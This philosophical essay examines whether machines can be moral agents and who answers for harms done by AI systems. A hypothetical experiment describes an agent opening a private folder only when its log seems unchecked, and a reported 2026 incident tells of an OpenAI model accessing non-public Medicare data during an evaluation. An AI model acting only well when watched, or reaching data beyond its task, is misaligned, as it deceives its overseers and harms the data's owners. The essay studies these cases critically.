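Under Danaher's principle for comparing beings, if a robot's behaviour matches that of a being to whom we ascribe rights and duties, we must either ascribe them to the robot too or reconsider our grounds for ascribing them to the other being. Because the principle covers duties as well as rights, it suggests a parallel argument that a robot which behaves like a moral agent is one. There are two reasons to be careful with this argument, and one to think it works better for moral agents than for moral patients.

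Wrongly believing that a robot can suffer has different consequences from wrongly counting it as a moral agent. If we wrongly deny that a robot can suffer, we may torture it, whereas if we wrongly believe that it can, we waste care on it, and Smids notes that someone might even risk their life to save it. Many people would rather err on the side of kindness. But if we wrongly count a robot as a moral agent, some of the blame for its actions may shift to it from the people who built or used it. An injured person may then have nobody to sue, which would benefit the manufacturer.

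*The Turing triage test* proposes that a machine will have moral standing like ours when it can take the place of one person in a choice between two lives and the choice remains the same dilemma. A machine could pass this test without being a moral agent, as a baby would. It could also keep promises and explain why others should, yet fail the test because nobody thinks its continued existence is as important as a human life.

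On the other hand, some of the proposed criteria for moral agency are abilities, which are hard to fake for long. An engineer can store a scream in a robot dog without giving it any pain, but nobody can store good replies to every possible chess position. A machine that keeps beating strong players from new positions can play chess, whatever happens inside it. Similarly, if moral agency requires noticing moral reasons, weighing them and changing course because of them, a machine that did so reliably in new situations might have that ability. Behaviour is therefore strong evidence of moral agency under Semler's criteria, but much weaker evidence under those of Himma and Véliz, who also require feeling. If they are right, a machine could behave like a moral agent without being one, just as the robot dog can scream without pain.

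### The moral Turing test

In Turing's game, an interrogator tries to tell a computer from a person by typed conversation. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the game to morality in 2000, restricting the conversation to moral questions to try to avoid disputes about which ethical theory is right. By this criterion, a machine would count as a moral agent if interrogators could not identify it with better than chance accuracy.

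Whether an interrogator does "better than chance" depends on how many games are played. Identifying the machine correctly in six games out of ten shows almost nothing, since someone guessing would do at least that well 38% of the time. But 600 correct answers in 1,000 games would be practically impossible by guessing. A machine that people recognise 60% of the time would therefore probably pass a short test and fail a long one. Anyone who uses the test has to specify how close to 50% counts as passing.

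DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, reports another difficulty that Allen and his colleagues saw. People often behave badly, and we might not accept from machines what we accept from each other. Judges might also identify a machine by its honesty if it never lied for its own advantage. Allen and his colleagues therefore also considered a comparative version of the test, in which judges decide whether the machine's conduct is less moral than the person's. Neither version requires consciousness, which DeBaets considers an advantage. On her view, a machine that consistently decides to act morally, and learns to do so better, can be a moral agent in a real sense. But she also requires it to have a body, empathy and an orientation towards the good, so she does not rely on conversation.

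Stahl raises two main objections in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004). The first is that the test assesses only what a machine says. A machine might argue brilliantly about honesty and still cheat people, just as an ethics lecturer might. This objection seems decisive against using conversation alone, and it is especially strong for a language-model agent, which can condemn reading other people's files while opening them.

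His other objection is that computers do not understand what their data mean. If I push an old lady off the pavement, whether I acted wrongly may depend on whether a reckless skater was about to hit her, whether she had asked me to, whether a lorry was coming, and countless other facts. No algorithm can settle in advance which facts are relevant. Stahl thinks people can tell which facts matter because they have grown up in a shared world, and he follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that words get their meaning from how people use them. A computer would have to learn as a child does, probably with a body and emotions, before it could hold a convincing conversation about the old lady. He therefore thought a computer was unlikely to pass any time soon, though he did not claim that it was impossible.

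Allen (2011) shared Stahl's doubts, writing in *The Future of Moral Machines* that machines capable of following moral principles, let alone understanding them, were still a remote prospect. Language models have since made Stahl's position harder to defend, because they can list the facts that would matter in the old lady's case without having had a childhood. Stahl can conclude either that they grasp meaning after all or that a convincing conversation does not require it. The second conclusion preserves his view of meaning, but he would have to give up his claim that the test would detect a machine that doesn't grasp it.

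### What people thought of the machines' answers

Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*, tried a version of the test with GPT-4. A representative sample of 299 American adults rated the quality of moral evaluations by people and by the model, without knowing which were which. They rated the model's reasoning higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. The researchers then told them that a computer had written some of the evaluations and asked them to identify the source of each, which they did significantly better than chance.

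GPT-4 passed the comparative version and failed the original one. The researchers suggest that people may have recognised the model partly because its answers seemed better. If so, a machine could fail the original test by being too good, as Allen and his colleagues feared. A wise person would also be easy to recognise among ordinary people, and nobody would take this as evidence that she was not a moral agent.

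In a 2025 follow-up, *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the advice in the *New York Times* column *The Ethicist*. Such results depend heavily on the material. Kilov and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet outperformed members of the public, but did worse than them when the moral features were mixed with irrelevant details.

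These experiments measure something narrower than Turing's game. Participants read finished answers and could not ask follow-up questions, which examiners usually use to find out whether a student has understood an essay or memorised it. The answers they judged were also comments on other people's conduct, and a person can follow good advice without settling whether the adviser is a moral agent. A reader might rate the advice in an anonymous book above a friend's without thinking that the book could be to blame for anything.

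### The imitation objection

A language model has learned from an enormous quantity of text in which people blame, apologise, forgive and explain themselves. We should expect it to sound like a moral agent whether or not it is one. The objection can be put like this:

1. Behaviour is evidence of moral understanding only if it is more likely when the understanding is present than when it is absent.
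2. A system that has learned from human moral writing will produce moral-sounding text whether or not it has moral understanding.
3. Therefore, moral-sounding text from such a system is little or no evidence that it has moral understanding.

Probability theory makes the first premise precise. Let M be the claim that a system has moral understanding, and B the behaviour we observe. Then:

odds of M after seeing B = odds of M before × P(B | M) / P(B | not M)

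Suppose we think it 10% likely that a model understands morality, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a model with understanding would give a fine speech about honesty 95% of the time and one without it 90% of the time, the ratio is about 1.06, and hearing such a speech should raise our estimate only to 10.5%. Suppose instead that the model passes a test that a model with understanding would pass 80% of the time and one that only imitates it 20% of the time. The ratio is 4, and our estimate should rise from 10% to about 31%. The numbers are invented, but they show why one well-chosen test can be stronger evidence than many fine speeches.

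The objection is strongest against what a model says about itself. When a person writes "I feel terrible about what I did", the feeling usually helps explain why they wrote it. When a model writes the same sentence, the explanation may instead be the feelings of the people whose writing it learned from. Smids makes a similar point about a robot dog programmed to scream, but a model can learn to write such sentences without anyone programming it to.

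The argument is weaker against moral reasoning, because the best way to imitate an ability may be to acquire it. Someone could pass for an accountant at a dinner party by memorising some jargon, but to pass for one at work for a year, she would have to learn accounting. Similarly, a three-year-old's first "sorry" is probably an imitation of her parents, and we do not conclude that she will never mean it. So the second premise is plausible for familiar sentiments but doubtful for sound judgements about cases unlike anything in the training text.

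Developers can make a behavioural test less informative by training systems to pass it. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* proposes using reinforcement learning to build systems that could pass, and describes a simulated environment in which a program learns to balance profit against fair dealing. Such a program might learn to care about fairness in some functional sense, or it might learn only to do what its scoring rewards. The more closely developers train a system towards a test, the less a pass shows which of these it has learned.

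### Behaviour that would still count

Consistency across contexts is harder to imitate than a good answer, as Danaher's example of the limping friend shows. A model that condemns a lie when working as a lawyer's assistant should condemn the same lie when it plays a salesman's coach, or explain why the cases differ. If someone points out an inconsistency, the model would give better evidence of moral agency by withdrawing one judgement and acting on the other than by promising to be more careful.

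Conduct when nobody seems to be watching would also be informative. Researchers could give the language-model agent a task that would be easier if it opened a private folder, then vary whether the folder's owner objects and whether the agent has reason to believe anyone will check its log.

| Owner objects, log checked | Owner objects, log apparently not checked | Owner has agreed | Natural explanation |
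|---|---|---|---|
| Opens | Opens | Opens | Only the task affects its choice |
| Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | It follows a fixed rule about private folders |
| Leaves alone | Opens | Opens | It avoids getting caught |
| Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Opens | It responds to the owner's wishes |

Counting only the last pattern in favour of moral agency would confuse being a moral agent with being a good one. An embezzler who steals only when the auditors are away shows that she knows others would object. Similarly, an agent that opened the folder only when nobody would check might show more understanding of other people's objections than one that always opened it. But it might have learned only that opening the folder lowers its score when the logs are checked, as a dog may learn not to steal sausages while its owner is in the kitchen.

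The last pattern isn't conclusive either, because a rule such as "open private folders only with consent" would produce it. Researchers could then test a case that the rule handles badly, such as one where the owner is unconscious and the folder lists the drugs she is allergic to. But the agent may have recognised the experiment. An agent that treats every situation as a possible test would behave well in all of them, and we would learn little from its good behaviour about what it would do if it were sure it was alone.

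How the agent behaves after causing harm may be even more revealing. Suppose it opens the folder and later finds a note showing that the owner minded. If it told her without being prompted, undid what it could and left the next such folder alone, it would come close to what Sullins means by behaving as if it had a responsibility to somebody. Apologizing only when she complains would not come close, since almost any model can write an apology.

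## Treating machines as moral agents without deciding whether they are

It could take years to find out whether a machine responds to moral reasons, and if moral agency requires feeling, nobody may ever know whether a machine has it. Meanwhile, people who work with machines have to decide whether to rely on a machine's promises, scold it, or complain about it to someone else. Some philosophers think people can make these decisions without knowing whether the machine is a moral agent.

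### Going by appearances

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, suggests that we stop asking whether machines have minds and ask instead how they appear to us and what follows from that morally. He starts from how people treat each other. When a colleague breaks a promise, we go by how she seems to us and imagine ourselves in her place, without investigating whether she has free will. Similarly, a court deciding whether a man was responsible for a killing can't inspect his state of mind at the time, so it reconstructs the scene and his history with the victim. Some reconstructions are better than others, so Coeckelbergh thinks judgments based on appearances can still be mistaken.

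Coeckelbergh calls the responsibility we ascribe in this way "virtual responsibility". We may ascribe it to humans and non-humans alike, to the extent that they appear free, rational and morally sensitive. A speed bump changes how people drive, but it does not appear to be an agent. A pet may seem to have a will of its own without seeming to know right from wrong. In 2009, Coeckelbergh thought no existing machine appeared to be a moral agent. He concluded that when a machine did harm, we should blame its users and designers unless they could show they were not responsible.

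This conclusion is harder to draw from his premises now. A language model can describe guilt, describe how a stranger would feel and give moral reasons for refusing a request. If appearance is what counts, part of the responsibility might move from the designers to their product just because they made it talk well. Coeckelbergh recognises that designers choose the "mask" a machine wears, but this seems to be a reason not to base responsibility on it. A firm could give the same program a warm, thoughtful voice or a flat, mechanical one, and the harm to a customer would be the same.

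The comparison with courts also has a limit. A court relies on appearances as evidence of the defendant's state of mind because it has nothing better, and it may revise its judgment if a brain scan shows that the defendant had a tumour.

Coeckelbergh thinks that virtual responsibility calls for virtual blame and punishment at most. Designers would only need to build a robot that looked unhappy when its owner scolded it. People could satisfy a desire for revenge without making anyone suffer. But he doubts that this would be much of a benefit and thinks such punishment would probably make society less humane.

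### Whether everyone could be wrong

Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, describes a robot gardener that shows convincing signs of distress when its owner treats it harshly for disappointing work. According to social relationism, a view Torrance attributes to Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, there is no correct answer to whether the robot is really distressed, or whether its owner wrongs it, beyond what society comes to accept. As a realist, Torrance thinks a whole society could be mistaken, either by pitying a machine that feels nothing or by ignoring one that is in agony.

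Torrance points out that a question can have an answer even if people disagree about how to find it. Scientists may disagree about what would prove that there is life in a distant solar system, but whether there is life there does not depend on their views. He also imagines a future conference at which robots debate whether humans are conscious, and some say that the answer depends on their society's attitudes rather than on facts. A human who overheard them would surely think that they had missed something. If our pain is real whatever robots agree about it, then whether a robot feels pain presumably does not depend on human agreement either.

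This is persuasive about pain, but responsibility is partly a matter of agreement. A club's elected treasurer has to answer for its accounts because the members have agreed that she should. Their agreement cannot make it true that she stole the money or understood the papers she signed. So people might be able to make a machine answerable for something by agreeing to treat it as answerable, but that would not make it understand what it did.

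Torrance's objection applies only partly to Coeckelbergh's 2009 article, which leaves open what machines really are and claims only that appearances justify us in treating them in certain ways. A realist can still ask what happens if the appearances mislead us. Torrance notes that they can mislead us about moral agency as well as suffering. If we ascribe too much responsibility to a machine, we may overlook what its designers and users did. If we ascribe too little, we may blame people for what was not their fault. To reduce the risk of mistakes about consciousness and moral status, Torrance proposes eleven conditions to check, ranging from a brain-like structure to ethical commitments that do not come only from programmed rules.

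### Quasi-responsibility

Stahl doubted that a computer could pass a moral Turing test, but he found another way to include computers in moral life. In *Responsible computers?* (2006), he accepts that computers cannot be responsible in the usual sense because they have no intentions, freedom or emotions, and threats do not work on them because they feel no fear. But he says people often fail to meet the usual conditions too. For example, we know that driving contributes to global warming, but no individual driver can stop it.

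Stahl therefore asks what responsibility is for. In his view, people construct it for social purposes, connecting someone with an outcome and attaching sanctions to bring about a better state of affairs. Holding a computer "quasi-responsible" means doing this without asking whether the computer meets the usual conditions. He uses a new word because the benefits of calling a computer responsible would not show that it is. The word follows Paul Ricoeur, who ascribed "quasi-agency" to states and nations.

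Stahl's example is the planning software of a large multinational company. It collects data, models markets and shapes decisions that may cost people their jobs. So many people have worked on it for so long that nobody can trace a decision to any of them. If we held the software quasi-responsible, we could attach blame or financial liability to it. People might then stop using it, or a court might ban it, which he compares to a death sentence.

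Stahl admits that all such sanctions ultimately affect people, including the shareholders and the vendor. He still thinks it is worth starting with the software, because nobody knows how to divide responsibility among so many contributors, most of whom could not have foreseen the result. This is a real difficulty, but it is not clear that calling the software quasi-responsible helps. Regulators take dangerous drugs off the market without holding the drugs responsible. Quasi-responsibility would achieve more if each system came with money, such as an insurance fund its owner had to pay into. Anyone the software harmed could then claim from the fund without first finding out which programmer was at fault.

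Floridi and Sanders had already suggested that programs could be accountable without being responsible. Stahl claims less than they do, because quasi-responsibility does not imply that a computer is an agent of any kind. He insists that quasi-responsibility should not be a general excuse for people, and thinks that it gives them an additional duty to prepare systems to bear it.

He leaves open whether the hardware, the software or both would be quasi-responsible. The question is difficult for the language-model agent because many copies of the same model may be running at once, each with its own task and tools. If one of them opens private files, a sanction against "the agent" could mean stopping that copy, changing its instructions or withdrawing the model from everyone who uses it.

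### Which practices should include machines?

Behdadi and Munthe propose asking how, and how far, machines should take part in practices in which we normally assume that everyone involved is a moral agent, instead of asking what makes something a moral agent. They think we could do this without using the term "moral agent".

One of their reasons is that theories that disagree about moral agency can recommend the same treatment. They cite Johansson, who argued in 2010 that moral agency may require mental states, but that we should treat anything that shows the usual signs of them as if it had them. A functionalist thinks that showing those signs is all there is to having mental states. Both would treat a machine that showed the signs as a moral agent, so their disagreement doesn't affect what anyone should do.

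Behdadi and Munthe suggest that we consider the value of the machine's task, the harm it could do and the wider effects of working closely with it. They suggest comparing very advanced machines with children, whom we come to see differently as they grow up. For example, parents might let a girl look after a hamster for a few years before they let her look after her brother.

However, the old questions about what a machine can do or feel return when we look at some practices. Whether a program should sign for deliveries depends mainly on how reliable it is and who pays for its mistakes. But whether it should be a witness in court also depends on whether it can mean what it says, and some people would object to a program on a jury because it cannot feel. Behdadi and Munthe allow for this by saying that the arguments from both sides of the old debate can serve as reasons for or against including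 machines. Their proposal is still useful because it replaces one question with several that may have different answers.

They also see a problem with drawing the line, because any standard that keeps machines out of a practice may exclude some humans who belong there, and any standard that admits all of those humans may admit machines that don't belong. If we held responsible only those who can explain their conduct in words, we would exclude some people who have lost their speech and admit a fluent chatbot. Behdadi and Munthe similarly worry that if usefulness is enough to justify holding machines responsible, it might also justify holding infants responsible.

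Behdadi and Munthe suggest that when we are unsure whether something is a moral agent, we should err on the side of including it. This is less safe when we assign blame, because blaming a machine may shield people from responsibility.

### What blaming a machine could achieve

Suppose the owner of the private files finds out what the language-model agent did and sends it an angry message. Whether this makes sense depends on what she wants from it.

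| What the owner may want | Could blaming the agent provide it? |
|---|---|
| An explanation | In part. The log shows what the agent did, and the agent can write down reasons, but these may not be what led it to act |
| Better conduct in future | In part. Her message may affect the rest of the task, but a lasting change usually requires the developers or a stored record |
| A warning to others | Hardly, unless people who build or use such agents hear of it |
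| Compensation | No, unless somebody has given the agent money |
| Regret | Only if the agent can regret something |

Stahl considers deterrence the main moral purpose of punishment. He explains that a threat works on people who can foresee the penalty, weigh it against what they would gain, and mind suffering it. Training a model with rewards and penalties resembles punishment but does not rely on threats. A shop assistant might leave the till alone because she fears a fine, whereas a low score during training changes the model itself, making it less likely to repeat what it did. If a model did take possible retraining into account, a threat might influence it, but might only teach it to hide what it does.

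Himma's view that blame makes sense only for a being that can feel shame does not hold for every purpose of blame. The owner of the files can get an explanation and compensation from a company's insurer, and it does not matter to her whether the insurer feels anything. She can also use blame to tell other people that her files are private and that nobody should have opened them, which they can understand even if the agent does not.

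She cannot get acknowledgement from whoever wronged her. The agent may say it is deeply sorry, but this will mean less to her once she learns that it apologises the same way for a misplaced comma. A robot that looked miserable would have the same defect. It might even leave her worse off if scolding it satisfied her and she never complained to the company, which could have changed how its agents treat private files.

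### What people's judgements about machines can show

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing notes that people tend to treat computers as if they were moral agents. It cites work going back to Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's 1996 book *The Media Equation*, including a 2013 experiment by Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues on emotional reactions to a robot. It adds that most philosophers nevertheless deny that current computers are moral agents, if being one would mean they could be responsible.

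Findings about how people assign blame cannot show which assignments are right. Suppose researchers tell 200 people about an AI agent that opened private files during a task, and ask them to divide 100 points of blame between the agent, the company that built it and the person who gave it the task. Half read that "the agent decided to open the files", and the other half read that "the software opened the files". Suppose the first group gives the company 40 points on average and the second gives it 60. The difference would show that wording affects whom people blame, but not which group is right, since the program did the same thing in both stories.

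Agreement between the groups would not settle the matter either. Medieval courts sometimes tried pigs for killing children, and a survey of the townspeople might have found broad support for the verdict. Torrance gives a more serious example in the other direction. People have often falsely denied that those they oppressed could suffer, and used that denial to excuse their cruelty.

The experiment's design also assumes that blame is a fixed total to be divided. Because there are only 100 points, participants cannot blame the agent more without blaming someone else less. But if two burglars break into a house together, the presence of one does not make the other less guilty.

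Surveys of this kind would matter a great deal to Stahl, however, because quasi-responsibility is worth having only if it improves things. If calling a machine responsible made people expect less of the company behind it, that would be a direct argument against doing so.

### Who answered for the Medicare breach

An event in 2026 closely resembles the case of the language-model agent. On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model opened non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that the model did this while searching for answers during an evaluation. OpenAI says the model opened no personal health records. The company found out in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. Its chief strategy officer,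 Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October.

Much of what Kwon apologised for had nothing to do with the model's moral status, since people caused the delay. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* (2026), he explains that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He also says that the breach was accidental. Nobody at the company intended it, but that leaves open whether the model intended anything. An employee's break-in at an office is not an accident just because her employer knew nothing about it.

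Press reports called the agent "rogue", which makes the machine sound like the culprit. The phrase "a technical situation" makes the breach sound like an equipment fault. Either description can distract from what people did, so avoiding the word "agent" would not be enough to keep attention on their conduct.

The committee could have questioned the model, and it might have given a plausible account of why it entered the portal. But it could not have committed OpenAI to reporting the next breach promptly, and the company might have replaced it with another model by then. Kwon could speak for the company, and parliament can later ask whether it did what he said it would. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), the government is considering whether to make companies report such incidents and whether the breach broke Australian law. These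 are sensible responses even if the model is a moral agent.

### Does blaming the machine protect people?

Johnson worries that calling computers agents separates them from the people who make and use them. Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, observed in the 1990s that people were already saying "it was the computer's fault." She listed blaming the computer as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are that many people contribute to a system, that people accept bugs as inevitable, and that companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it.

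All of this can happen with a machine that nobody considers an agent. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom eventually died. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and inadequate follow-up of earlier accidents. Investigators found it hard to blame any one person. If the machine had been able to talk about its decisions, everyone else could easily have blamed it.

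Defenders of machine agency can reply that blame can be shared. Sven Nyholm, whom Behdadi and Munthe discuss, proposes that machines in collaborative work share agency and responsibility with people. Johnson herself thinks we can evaluate the designer, the artefact and the user together, though she does not blame the artefact. Nissenbaum distinguishes liability, where we look for someone to pay and may let everyone else go, from accountability, which applies to everyone who contributed. Behdadi and Munthe add that volunteering to take responsibility for another person's act does not make that person less blameworthy. So if the model deserved blame for entering the Medicare portal, Kwon's apology did not remove it. Nor could any guilt on the model's part excuse the company for how it tested the model or for its late report.

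The reply shows that we can blame a machine without excusing people, but we might still excuse them. A company has an interest in letting its product take the blame, and compensation, unlike guilt, is a fixed sum to be divided. A machine that owns nothing cannot pay its share, so the injured person loses whatever amount is assigned to it. Lawmakers could prevent this by deciding in advance who pays, for example the developer when a model exceeds its task and the user when the task itself was harmful. They could do so without agreeing on whether any model is a moral agent.
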